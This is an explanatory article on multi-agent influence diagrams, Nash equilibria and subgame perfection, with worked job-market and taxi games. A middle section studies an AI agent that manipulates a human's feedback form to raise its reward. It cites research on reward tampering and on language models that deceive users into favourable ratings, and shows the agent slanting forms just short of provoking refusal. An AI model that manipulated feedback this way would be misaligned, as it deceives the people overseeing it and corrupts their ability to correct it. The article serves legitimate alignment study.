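# Subgame perfection and non-credible threats in multi-agent influence diagrams

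## What is a multi-agent influence diagram, and what does it predict?

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents a game, a situation in which several players make choices and each player's payoff can depend on what the others choose. The nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and the arrows show what depends on what and who knows what. Given the probabilities and payoffs, an analyst can solve the diagram by working out what the players would do if each pursued their own payoff. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan.

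Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and some of these exist only because of a threat that the player making it would have no reason to carry out. Game theorists developed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, to rule out such equilibria. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) extended it from older representations of games to these diagrams. They did this partly to help researchers who predict an AI system's behaviour from its incentives, and who had mostly worked with single-agent diagrams.

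### Nodes and arrows

Howard and Matheson described influence diagrams with one decision-maker in 1984. Koller and Milch (2001) extended them to several players in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They say others had seen this idea at least fifteen years earlier but had not pursued it. Their reason for the extension was mostly computational. A game tree, the standard way to draw a game, branches at every move, so it grows exponentially with the number of moves, and the algorithms that search it for equilibria soon become impractical. The longer journal version, Koller and Milch (2003), which has the same title, adds that traditional representations obscure much of the structure of real-world games.

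Their first example is a quarrel between neighbours. Alice wants to build a patio, which would be worth more to her with an ocean view, but Bob's tree blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick. He can pay for a tree doctor, who makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a tree doctor came but unable to observe the tree's health directly.

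The diagram of this story has three types of node:

- Chance nodes (ovals) stand for things that no player chooses: whether the tree gets sick, whether it dies.
- Decision nodes (rectangles) each belong to one player. Alice has two, poisoning and building, and Bob has one, calling the doctor.
- Utility nodes (diamonds) also belong to a player and hold that player's payoffs. A player with several utility nodes receives their sum.

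An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node shows that the node depends on the arrow's source. For example, the tree's chance of dying depends on whether it is sick and whether a doctor came. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent observes before choosing, so the arrow from the tree's sickness to Bob's decision means that Bob observes the sickness before he chooses. There is no arrow from Alice's poisoning to Bob's decision because he does not observe it. Hammond and colleagues draw the information arrows dotted and the others solid. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

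Adding a probability table to each chance node and a payoff table to each utility node turns the graph into a parametrised diagram, which Hammond and colleagues call a multi-agent influence model. The decision nodes still have no probabilities, because the players choose those probabilities themselves.

### From decision rules to an equilibrium

A decision context is a particular set of values for what a player observes at a decision node. Bob's decision has two contexts, a sick tree and a healthy one. A decision rule gives the probability that the player picks each option in each context. "Call the doctor if the tree is sick, otherwise do nothing" is a decision rule, and so is "toss a coin either way". A player's policy consists of one decision rule for each of that player's decision nodes, and a policy profile consists of every player's policy.

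A decision rule has the same form as a chance node's probability table, since both give a distribution over outcomes for each combination of values of the node's parents (the nodes whose arrows lead into it). Koller and Milch use this fact to turn a decision node into a chance node by fixing a rule there. Once every decision node has a fixed rule, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph of random variables in which each variable has a probability table given its parents. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete course of events, and each player's expected utility is the average of their utility over these courses, weighted by probability.

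*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a second game, the job market game, which is small enough to calculate in full. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, knows which, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm then hires or rejects the worker through an automated system, which observes the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university lowers it by 1 if the worker is hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker, and gets 0 if it rejects a lazy one.

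Write $t$ for temperament, $e$ for education and $h$ for the hiring decision. Under a policy profile $\pi$, consisting of the worker's rule $\pi_1$ and the firm's rule $\pi_2$, player $i$ has expected utility

$$EU_i(\pi) = \sum_{t,e,h} \Pr(t)\,\pi_1(e \mid t)\,\pi_2(h \mid e)\,u_i(t,e,h)$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for each player, no other policy gives a higher expected utility while the other player's policy stays as it is.

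Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. It is not an equilibrium for only the hard workers to study and the firm to hire only graduates. Under these strategies, the worker's expected utility is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and the firm's is 1.5. But a lazy worker who went to university would get 5 − 2 = 3 instead of 0, so the worker could raise their expected utility to 3.5 by studying whether hard-working or lazy.

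If both types study and the firm still hires only graduates, the firm's expected utility falls to ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5. Rejecting graduates would give it −0.5, so it has no reason to change. The worker has no reason to change either, so this profile is a Nash equilibrium. Another Nash equilibrium is for nobody to study and the firm to hire everybody, which gives the worker 5 and the firm 0.5 again.

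In the equilibrium where everyone studies, no one without a degree applies. The firm's plan for such applicants therefore doesn't affect its own expected utility, so Nash equilibrium doesn't require the plan to be one the firm would want to carry out. But the worker goes to university because of that plan. Here the plan is defensible, because rejecting non-graduates is the better choice if the firm believes that fewer than a third of them are hard-working. In other games, an equilibrium can contain an empty threat, which is a plan the player would drop if the situation it was meant for ever arose.

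### Reading independence off the graph

The missing arrows in a Bayesian network often guarantee that one variable is of no use for predicting another, whatever the probabilities in the tables. The test for this is called d-separation, and the later definition of a subgame uses it to determine when a player can ignore another player's decision rule. Two nodes are d-separated if the variables already known block every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether a path is blocked depends on three patterns of arrows that can occur along it.

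Knowing the middle variable of a **chain** blocks the path between its ends. In the job market game, temperament influences education and education influences hiring. Someone who does not know the worker's education can learn something about the hiring decision from the worker's temperament. Once they know the education, they learn nothing more from temperament, because the hiring system never observed it.

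Temperament is the common cause in a **fork**, with one arrow to education and another to the firm's payoff. For a given hiring decision, a degree can help predict the payoff, but only because temperament affects both. Knowing temperament as well blocks this path, so the degree then adds no information about the payoff.

In a **collider**, two arrows point into the same variable, and the rule is reversed. Suppose that frost, as well as poison, could make Bob's tree sick. As long as nobody knows the state of the tree, learning whether there was a frost doesn't help anyone work out whether Alice used poison. If the tree is known to be sick, the two become connected, and learning that there was a hard frost makes poison a less likely explanation. A collider blocks a path until someone learns its value, or the value of something further down the arrows, such as Bob's call to the tree doctor.

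A set of known variables d-separates two nodes when it blocks every path between them. For example, knowing the worker's education d-separates temperament from the hiring decision. It blocks the chain between them, and every other path is blocked at a payoff node where two arrows meet and whose value is unknown. D-separation guarantees independence under any choice of numbers. Hammond and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that two nodes that are not d-separated are dependent for at least one choice of numbers, though perhaps not the one being used.

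### The same game as a tree

The older way to draw a game is as a game tree, also called the extensive form. The tree starts from a single root and branches at each move by a player or by chance, so every possible course of play is a separate path to a leaf, where the payoffs are written. In the job market game, the root is a chance move that determines the worker's temperament. The worker then chooses at one of two nodes and the firm at one of four, which gives eight leaves.

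The firm has four nodes in the tree, but it can only tell a graduate from a non-graduate, not a hard-working graduate from a lazy one. The tree records this with information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart and at which the player must therefore act in the same way. The firm's four nodes form two such sets, one for graduates and one for non-graduates. In the diagram, the firm has one decision node, with an arrow into it from education but none from temperament. The missing arrow shows that the firm cannot observe temperament, and each information set in the tree matches one decision context in the diagram. The diagram also makes it easier to see that the firm does not care about education itself, only about whom it hires, because there is no arrow from education to the firm's utility. A reader of the tree would have to compare payoffs across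 the leaves to find this out.

Koller and Milch show how to turn any diagram into a tree. They list the decisions, and the chance events that some player observes, in an order that follows the arrows, and the tree branches on each in turn. Two nodes of the same decision belong to one information set when the player has observed the same values at both. Every policy profile has the same expected payoffs in the tree as in the diagram, so the two represent the same game.

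The diagram can be much smaller than the game tree. Koller and Milch imagine a road under construction from north to south, with a plot of land for each of *n* owners. Each owner has private information about their plot, sees what stands immediately to the north, and decides what to build. The diagram needs *n* chance nodes and *n* decision nodes, with at most three arrows into each decision, so it grows in proportion to *n*. The tree must branch on all 2*n* nodes. With three types of building, it has 6,561 leaves for four plots and 3⁶⁸ for 34. Koller and Milch solved the game with 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes by splitting the diagram into small pieces and solving them one after another.

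Trees work better than diagrams when the game is asymmetric, for example when one move ends the game and another leads to a long series of further choices. Koller and Milch acknowledge that a naive diagram of such a game can be exponentially larger than the tree. Hammond and colleagues later gave a way to convert any tree into a diagram of at most the same size, but they also acknowledge that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better.

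A subgame is a part of a game tree that can be treated as a game by itself. It consists of a node and everything below it, provided that it contains the whole of every information set it touches. Such a subtree is called closed under information sets and descendants. The entire tree is always a subgame, and any smaller subgame is called proper. The job market tree has no proper subgames. For example, the subtree starting at "the worker is hard-working" includes one of the two nodes at which the firm faces a graduate, but the other is on the lazy side, so the subtree contains only part of that information set.

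The number of subgames in a tree thus depends on what the players can see. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give the example of a country that either means its threat of retaliation or is bluffing, and an adversary that then attacks or holds back. If the adversary can't tell whether the country is bluffing, its two decision nodes share an information set, so the tree has no proper subgame. If it can tell, each of those nodes starts a proper subgame.

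### Why refine Nash equilibrium at all?

Koller and Milch used Nash equilibrium and listed its refinements among the questions they left open. The economist Reinhard Selten had begun refining Nash equilibrium for game trees in a 1965 German paper on oligopoly. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he explained that he wanted to rule out equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in subgames that play never reaches. Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize that Selten shared, described the problem in terms of threats and promises that are empty because carrying them out would not be in the player's interest.

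The 1965 standard requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. By 1975 Selten had concluded that this did not remove all the difficulties with unreached parts of a game, so he renamed the standard "subgame perfect" and proposed a stronger one. The job market tree has this kind of difficulty. Its only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection keeps both of the equilibria found above and adds no restriction on how the firm responds to an applicant who was never expected to appear.

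## How can an equilibrium rest on a human's empty threat to withhold feedback?

The empty threats that Selten wanted to rule out can also arise between a person and an AI system that learns from her feedback. She may plan to stop giving feedback if the system manipulates her, and the system may behave well because of that plan, even if she would in fact keep giving feedback after being manipulated. The simplest diagrams of such systems can't represent this threat because the AI agent is the only decision-maker in them.

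### The human as a chance node

A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. Designers often fail to write a reward function that matches what the user wants. In online reward modelling, the user keeps giving feedback while the agent works, and this feedback updates the reward function. If the agent finds a way to score well without being useful, the user can give that behaviour a low rating.

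Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worried that the agent could influence the feedback process. It might prevent the user from giving feedback and keep exploiting a faulty reward function, or it might manipulate her into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting her. They call both feedback tampering.

The analysis uses a causal influence diagram, which has one decision-maker and whose arrows into chance and utility nodes stand for causes. The user's feedback is a chance node. The agent's actions affect the feedback, and it affects the agent's later reward. In this analysis, an agent may have a tampering incentive towards a node if a path of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions, through that node, to the agent's utility. The part of the path after the node must avoid the agent's own later actions. If every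 path from the node to the agent's utility went through those actions, the node could only help the agent by informing its choices, so the agent would only have a reason to make the node more informative.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banking goal yields a reward of 10 and the medical goal a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother yields 9 more reward than asking the father, so the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the reward function the agent can expect to learn depends on its actions, and they compare this to Everitt and Hutter's tampering incentive. If the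 parents always agree, the child cannot rig the process and only learns what they both think.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides some evidence of this behaviour in practice. It describes language models that manipulated users into giving favourable feedback. It calls this "feedback gaming" because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting effect on the user, such as a change in her values.

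In these models of learning, the human's response is part of the agent's environment. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the parents always give a definite answer, so the mother could not refuse to reply even if she realised why the child had come to her. Everitt and Hutter illustrate a related problem, in which the agent alters the reward function directly. In their example, the user is one square on a grid, and when the agent steps on that square, the reward function resets to the one she intended, whatever the agent did beforehand.

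A chance node's probability table could also describe a user who usually stops responding after an attempt to manipulate her. But the modeller has to write that table, and a one-agent diagram cannot test whether the user would want to act as the table describes. Everitt and Hutter discuss a proposal to derive the table by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally to get the intended task done. They object that the resulting table does not describe feedback the agent has already corrupted, since a manipulated user may no longer act that way.

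### Giving the human a decision

Everitt and Hutter's remedies change what the agent optimises. For example, a designer can score the agent with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, so that manipulating the actual feedback no longer raises its score. A human who can refuse feedback could instead leave the agent's incentive in place and try to ensure that the agent loses more than it gains by manipulating.

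Suppose an AI agent finishes a task and asks a human to fill in a feedback form. It can send her a neutral form (*n*, for "does not manipulate") or one with questions that steer her towards favourable answers (*m*, for "manipulates"). She sees which form it sent, then either gives feedback (*f*) or refuses (*r*). Her feedback benefits them both, because it raises the agent's reward and improves its later work for her.

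The payoffs are illustrative and do not come from a published study:

- If the agent does not manipulate and she gives feedback, the agent gets 2 and she gets 3.
- If it manipulates and she gives feedback, the agent gets 3 and she gets 1. The slanted form flatters the agent, but some of what she wants to say still gets through.
- If she refuses, both get 0, whichever form the agent sent.

The diagram of this feedback game has two decision nodes and two utility nodes. A dotted arrow runs from the agent's decision to the human's, because she observes it, and both decisions have arrows to both utilities. One path runs from the agent's decision through the human's feedback to the agent's utility. Everitt and Hutter say their criterion does not depend on whether such a path passes through another agent's action, so the agent may have a tampering incentive. Whether the agent manipulates in equilibrium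 depends on what the human plans to do.

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, also moved the problem to settings with several agents, including humans who act alongside the learning systems. They are concerned that one agent may manipulate another's reward function to change the other's behavior. The feedback game is narrower because the human decides only whether to respond.

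She has two options in each of two decision contexts, an even-handed form and a slanted one, so she has four pure decision rules (rules that leave nothing to chance). The agent has two such rules. The table gives the payoffs for all eight combinations, with the agent's payoff first.

| The human's rule | Agent does not manipulate | Agent manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Always give feedback | 2, 3 | 3, 1 (equilibrium) |
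| Give feedback only if not manipulated | 2, 3 (equilibrium) | 0, 0 |
| Give feedback only if manipulated | 0, 0 | 3, 1 (equilibrium) |
| Never give feedback | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In an equilibrium, the agent has no better cell in the same row and the human has none in the same column. Going through the rows:

- If she always gives feedback, the agent gets 3 by manipulating and 2 by not manipulating, so only manipulation can be part of an equilibrium. It is one, because no entry in the right-hand column gives her more than 1.
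- If she gives feedback only when the agent has not manipulated her, the agent gets 2 by behaving well and 0 by manipulating. It behaves well, and she gets 3, the most she can get in the game.
- If she gives feedback only when the agent has manipulated her, the agent gets 3 by manipulating and 0 otherwise. It manipulates, and she again gets 1, her best available payoff in that column.
- If she never gives feedback, the agent gets 0 either way and has no reason to change. But she does, since giving feedback would bring her 3 after an even-handed form and 1 after a slanted one.

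So the game has three Nash equilibria in pure rules. Two of them contain a non-credible threat.

In the equilibrium where the agent does not manipulate, the human plans to refuse a slanted form. If one arrived, she would get 0 for refusing it and 1 for filling it in, so an agent that expected her to fill it in would send one. Her best outcome in the game therefore depends on a plan she would have reason to abandon if a slanted form arrived.

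The equilibrium where the human gives feedback only if manipulated is odder. She plans to refuse an even-handed form, even though refusing would lower her payoff by 3. The threat also doesn't help her, because it discourages the behaviour she would prefer. The agent would still manipulate if she always gave feedback, so removing the threat would not change what happens.

That leaves the equilibrium in which she always gives feedback and the agent manipulates. Giving feedback is her better choice after either form, so her plan contains no empty threat. She gets 1, and the agent gets 3.

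Hammond and colleagues use a game with the same pattern. Two self-driving taxis choose in turn whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one, and the second sees where the first has stopped. In one equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to park at the expensive hotel wherever the first stops, so the first goes to the cheap one. But if the first had parked at the expensive hotel, the second would have earned 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 at the expensive one. This game also has three pure Nash equilibria, and two of them contain non-credible threats like this one.

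### Why the threat passes the Nash test

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent manipulates. Let $q_n$ be the probability that the human gives feedback on an even-handed form, and $q_m$ the probability that she gives it on a slanted one. Their expected utilities are

$$EU_{\text{agent}} = 2(1-p)\,q_n + 3p\,q_m$$

$$EU_{\text{human}} = 3(1-p)\,q_n + p\,q_m$$

Her plan for a slanted form appears only in the last term, where $p$ multiplies it. If the agent never manipulates, $p$ is 0 and so is that term. Her expected utility is then 3 whether she plans to accept every slanted form or none. The threat therefore passes the Nash test for the same reason as the firm's plan for applicants without a degree in the job market game.

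The same number $q_m$ does matter to the agent. When the agent considers manipulating, it compares its payoff at $p = 0$ with its payoff at $p = 1$, and the second depends on the human's planned response. Her plan can therefore determine what the agent does, and it would lower her payoff only if the agent manipulated anyway.

She doesn't have to plan to refuse every slanted form. If she always accepts an even-handed form, the agent gets 2 by sending one and $3q_m$ by sending a slanted one. The agent gains nothing by manipulating as long as $q_m$ is at most 2/3, so a plan to refuse one slanted form in three is enough. The agent therefore behaves well in a range of equilibria, and in each of them she plans a refusal that would leave her worse off. In all the other equilibria, the agent always manipulates and she always accepts the slanted form, whatever she plans to do with an even-handed one.

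If the modeller turns the human's decision back into a chance node, the probabilities $q_n$ and $q_m$ in these formulas become entries in a table, and the agent does best to manipulate whenever $3q_m$ is greater than $2q_n$. The predicted action is manipulation if the table has her always respond, and good behaviour if it has her ignore slanted forms. Both predictions are correct for their tables, but the one-agent diagram doesn't include the human's payoffs, so it can't be used to work out which table she would choose to follow.

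The two-player diagram supplies those payoffs. Subgame perfection treats her response to the slanted form as a small game and uses the payoffs to check that response, even though the slanted form never arrives.

### When would she really refuse?

Refusing a slanted form is an empty threat here because giving feedback on it is worth 1 to her and refusing is worth 0. Let $v$ stand for what manipulated feedback is worth to her, with the other payoffs as they were. Once she has a slanted form in front of her, she compares $v$ with 0:

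- If $v$ is above 0, she does better to give feedback, and a threat to refuse is empty.
- If $v$ is exactly 0, the two options are equally good. Refusing would not hurt her, but she has no positive reason to refuse, so the agent cannot work out what she will do from her payoffs alone.
- If $v$ is below 0, refusing is strictly better and she would carry out the threat.

If $v = -1$, the feedback she gives on a slanted form might train the agent to serve her worse than no feedback would. She would refuse a slanted form and accept an even-handed one, so the agent would get 0 from the first and 2 from the second, and it does not manipulate. The outcome is the same as in the equilibrium that depended on a bluff, but here her threat to refuse is credible.

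When $v = -1$, there is still a Nash equilibrium in which the human never gives feedback and the agent manipulates. The agent gets 0 from either action, and the human would only lose by accepting the slanted form, so neither can gain by changing policy alone. This equilibrium depends on her refusing an even-handed form as well, which is an empty threat because refusing it would lower her payoff by 3. The game therefore still has an equilibrium that rests on an empty threat, even though her threat to refuse the slanted form is credible.

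Manipulation reduces the value of the human's feedback from 3 to $v$, and she is willing to refuse only if it removes all of that value. Her threat to refuse is therefore not credible against manipulation that takes only two-thirds of the benefit. If the agent could choose how far to slant the form, and a greater slant always brought it more reward, it would do best to stop just short of the point where she would rather refuse.

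The threat also works only if refusal leaves the agent worse off than behaving well. In the feedback game it does, because the agent gets 0 if the human refuses and 2 if it behaves well. But Everitt and Hutter describe a form of tampering in which the agent prevents the user from giving feedback, because it is profiting from a faulty reward function that her feedback would correct. Refusing to give feedback would help such an agent. If a manipulating agent got more than 2 when the human refused, her threat would fail even if the agent believed it. No Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that fails this way, because the agent would gain by manipulating. But one can rest on a threat that would deter the agent, even if the human would not want to carry it out.

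It is also hard to decide whether $v$ represents the human's valuation before or after manipulation. The game assumes that manipulation changes what her feedback achieves but not her preferences, which fits the "feedback gaming" described in the 2024 study. If the agent instead changed her values, she would use those changed values to decide whether to refuse, and she might see nothing wrong with the slanted form. The relevant $v$ is the one she acts on at that moment, so a threat she made sincerely beforehand could be empty by then.

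### Do people withhold feedback strategically?

The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports a 2016 finding that some people who train AI agents reward correct actions and ignore incorrect ones, while others concentrate on punishment or do nothing. It also reports that the instructions given to trainers can change their feedback. Rewarding correct actions and ignoring incorrect ones closely resembles "feedback only if not manipulated", but a trainer may do this out of habit or because of her instructions. If she would ignore bad behaviour regardless of her interests, a chance node describes her well enough, and the question of whether she is bluffing doesn't arise.

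Users of online platforms are a clearer case of withholding feedback for a purpose. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give the example of a Facebook user who finds a post interesting but does not click on it, because clicking would bring too many similar posts later. They also cite a lab experiment in which over half of users consciously adapted their behaviour in ways like this.

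The model is a repeated game between a user and a platform. In each round the platform recommends something, the user responds, and both receive a payoff. The platform then updates its beliefs about the user with Bayes' rule. A naive user picks the best response to the current recommendation, while a strategic user also considers how the response will affect later recommendations. The platform declares its method at the start, so the user knows it when choosing a strategy.

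Cen and colleagues find that, in this model, strategic behaviour that helps the user, such as withholding a click, can also raise the platform's payoff if its algorithm stays the same and its interests are close enough to the user's. But the data the platform collects under one algorithm then become less reliable for predicting what the user would do under another. Giving the platform a wider range of user models to choose from, which would normally help, can even lower its payoff. Cen and colleagues recommend designing algorithms that give users no reason to behave strategically and that guarantee users a minimum average payoff.

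The user in this model has a reason to withhold feedback that the human in the feedback game lacks. She loses something now by skipping an interesting post, but doing so improves what the platform shows her later. The feedback game ends after one form, so when $v = 1$ refusing lowers the human's utility by 1 and brings no later benefit. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the user a different advantage by letting her move first. She commits to a strategy for engaging with the algorithm, which observes her commitment, and by assumption she cannot go back on it.

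People can also respond to a system they distrust by giving it false feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers, the people whose judgements train a system, misreport what they think to pull it towards their own preferences. It shows that existing training methods are vulnerable to this and that a single strategic labeller can push the result arbitrarily far from what would be best for everyone. With $k$ labellers, any method that removes the incentive to misreport must in the worst case perform $k$ times worse than the best possible policy.

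The feedback game doesn't give the human the option of filling in a slanted form with deliberately harsh answers, which might let her punish the agent without giving up the benefit of responding. Whether this threat would be more believable than refusal again depends on how much harsh answers would be worth to her, compared with honest ones, once the form had arrived.

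## What is a subgame in an influence diagram, and how does it remove empty threats?

An analyst can tell whether a threat is empty only by looking at the game from the moment when the player would have to carry it out. In a game tree, that moment is a node, and the rest of the game is everything below it. An influence diagram has no such node, because a single decision node covers every situation in which the player might have to choose. Hammond and colleagues therefore define a subgame as a part of the diagram that an analyst can solve without knowing which decision rules the players use elsewhere. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it is also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

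Hammond and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the taxi game from the previous section, in which Taxi 2 sees which hotel Taxi 1 has picked before choosing its own. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. In the table below, Taxi 1's payoff comes first. Hammond and colleagues discuss Taxi 2's payoffs of 2 and 3 in the top row. The other numbers are illustrative, chosen to fit the story and give the same equilibria.

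| | Taxi 2 at the expensive hotel | Taxi 2 at the cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi 1 at the expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Taxi 1 at the cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The diagram has the same shape as the feedback game's, with an arrow from Taxi 1's decision to Taxi 2's and arrows from both decisions to both payoffs.

### When does one decision rely on another?

Taxi 1 needs to know Taxi 2's decision rule to choose the better hotel. If Taxi 2 always parks at the expensive hotel, Taxi 1 does better at the cheap one, where it gets 3 instead of 2. If Taxi 2 always goes to whichever hotel is free, Taxi 1 does better at the expensive one, where it gets 5 instead of 3. Taxi 2 doesn't need to know Taxi 1's rule, because it can already see where Taxi 1 has stopped.

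Koller and Milch called this kind of dependence strategic relevance. Decision B is relevant to decision A if changing only the rule at B can make an optimal rule at A no longer optimal, and the player cannot make it optimal again by correcting it only in decision contexts that had probability zero before the change. For example, "always park at the expensive hotel" is an optimal rule for Taxi 2 as long as Taxi 1 always goes to the cheap hotel, but it stops being optimal if Taxi 1 switches. The rule fails only in a situation that did not arise before the switch, and Taxi 2 can correct it by going to the cheap hotel when the expensive one is taken. Taxi 1's decision is therefore not relevant to Taxi 2's.

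(In both the 2021 and the 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues print this condition with the probabilities that hold after the change. Read literally, that would make Taxi 2 rely on Taxi 1, contrary to their own analysis of the game.)

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing a great many policy profiles. Koller and Milch found a test that uses only the arrows, and Hammond and colleagues extended it from decisions to chance and utility nodes under the name r-reachability. To test whether a node $V$ matters to a decision $D$ that belongs to player $i$:

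1. Add a new node $\hat V$ with one arrow, pointing into $V$. It stands for whatever sets the probabilities at $V$, which is a decision rule if $V$ is a decision and a table otherwise.
2. Pick out player $i$'s utility nodes that lie downstream of $D$. These are the only payoffs that the choice at $D$ can change.
3. Treat $D$, and everything the player observes there, as known.
4. Check whether $\hat V$ is d-separated from those utility nodes. If it is not, $V$ is r-reachable from $D$.

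In symbols, $V$ is r-reachable from $D$ when

$$\hat V \not\perp \left(U^i \cap \mathrm{Desc}_D\right) \mid \mathrm{Fa}_D$$

where $U^i$ is the set of player $i$'s utility nodes, $\mathrm{Desc}_D$ is everything downstream of $D$, and $\mathrm{Fa}_D$ is $D$ together with its parents. The stroke through the sign means "not d-separated". Some copies of the 2021 paper show the definition without the stroke, which would reverse every answer below, but the proof in the same paper uses the test with the stroke.

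To check whether Taxi 2's decision matters to Taxi 1, we follow the path from the new node through Taxi 2's decision to Taxi 1's payoff. The path is open because the only known variable, Taxi 1's own choice, is not on it. Taxi 1 therefore relies on Taxi 2.

To test whether Taxi 2 relies on Taxi 1, we point the new node into Taxi 1's decision. Every path from the new node to Taxi 2's payoff leaves that decision by an outgoing arrow, so the decision is the middle of a chain. Taxi 2 observes the decision, which blocks every path, so Taxi 2 doesn't rely on Taxi 1.

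A player's rule can still be relevant to another player who sees the resulting action. In the job market game, the firm sees whether the worker has a degree. The new node and temperament both point into education, and temperament also points to the firm's payoff. Education is therefore a collider whose value the firm knows, so the path from the new node through education and temperament to the firm's payoff is open. Intuitively, what a degree reveals about an applicant depends on which kinds of worker go to university. The worker also relies on the firm, because the firm's hiring rule determines whether a degree is worth having.

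The test flags a node as relevant to a decision exactly when the node is relevant for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs. It therefore never misses a relevant node, but it may flag one that is irrelevant under the numbers in the game at hand. For example, if Taxi 1 earned 5 at the expensive hotel and 1 at the cheap one whatever Taxi 2 did, it could ignore Taxi 2. A diagram that kept the arrow from Taxi 2's decision to Taxi 1's payoff would still show Taxi 1 relying on Taxi 2.

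### From reliance to subgames

The next step is to draw a relevance graph, which contains only the decisions and has an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. The taxi game gives a single arrow, from Taxi 1's decision to Taxi 2's. The job market game gives an arrow in each direction. (The 2023 paper draws all these arrows the other way round.)

When decisions form a cycle, the best rule at each one depends on the rules at the others, so an analyst has to solve them together. Hammond and colleagues group the decisions into strongly connected components, the largest sets within which following the arrows leads from any decision to any other. Drawing each component as one node produces a condensed relevance graph, which never contains a cycle.

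One of their examples is a version of Koller and Milch's road game with six plots, three on each side of the road. The relevance graph contains cycles, but its six decisions form three pairs, each with the decision for a western plot and the decision for its corresponding eastern plot. An analyst can solve the third pair by itself, then the second, and then the first.

A subgame also needs the chance and utility nodes that bear on its decisions. Hammond and colleagues collect these in a subgame base, a set of nodes that meets two conditions:

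- If a node is r-reachable from a decision in the set, that node is in the set too.
- If a directed path runs from one node in the set to another, every node along the path is in the set.

The reachability condition ensures that, given the values of the nodes outside the subgame, nothing outside can affect which rules are best inside. The path condition keeps the probabilities inside the subgame consistent with those of the original game, and also makes it possible to match these subgames with the ones in a game tree.

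In the taxi game, we start with Taxi 2's decision. Taxi 2's payoff node is reachable from this decision because a new node attached to that payoff is directly connected to it. Taxi 1's decision is not reachable, as the test above showed. Taxi 1's payoff node is also not reachable, because a new arrow into it meets the arrows from the two decisions at an unobserved collider. The set is therefore Taxi 2's decision and Taxi 2's payoff. No other node lies on a path between them, so both conditions hold.

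A subgame that includes Taxi 1's decision must also include Taxi 1's payoff, Taxi 2's decision and Taxi 2's payoff. That is the whole diagram, which always counts as a subgame of itself. The taxi game therefore has one proper subgame, in which only Taxi 2 chooses. Adding Taxi 1's payoff node to this subgame would still satisfy both conditions but would not affect Taxi 2's choice. When several subgames contain the same decisions, Hammond and colleagues solve only the smallest.

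The subgame keeps the arrows between its own nodes and loses the two that came from Taxi 1's decision. To fill in its numbers, the analyst fixes each outside node at a particular value and enters that value in the tables of the nodes inside. Only outside nodes with an arrow into the subgame make a difference. Here that means Taxi 1's decision, which has two possible values, so one proper subgame of the diagram gives two parametrised subgames:

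- If Taxi 1 has stopped at the expensive hotel, Taxi 2 gets 2 by joining it and 3 by going to the cheap hotel.
- If Taxi 1 has stopped at the cheap hotel, Taxi 2 gets 5 by going to the expensive hotel and 1 by joining it.

A parametrised subgame is feasible if at least one policy profile gives its outside values a positive probability. Both of these subgames are feasible, because Taxi 1 could stop at either hotel. A subgame can be feasible even if the players don't reach it in equilibrium, so an unused threat still gets checked as long as someone could provoke it.

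A subgame is infeasible if it requires a combination of values that no policies can produce. Suppose a camera always records Taxi 1's position correctly, and Taxi 2 sees both the position and the recording. Taxi 2's decision node still has a context in which Taxi 1 is at the expensive hotel while the camera shows it at the cheap one, even though the players can never reach it.

### Which equilibria survive?

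In 2021, Hammond and colleagues defined a subgame perfect equilibrium as a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every parametrised subgame. In 2023, they required this only in feasible "s-subgames", which are subgames built with Koller and Milch's original reachability test extended to all types of node. Under the newer definition, whether a profile is subgame perfect no longer depends on what Taxi 2 would do if a perfectly accurate camera were wrong. Under both definitions, every subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because the whole diagram is one of its own subgames.

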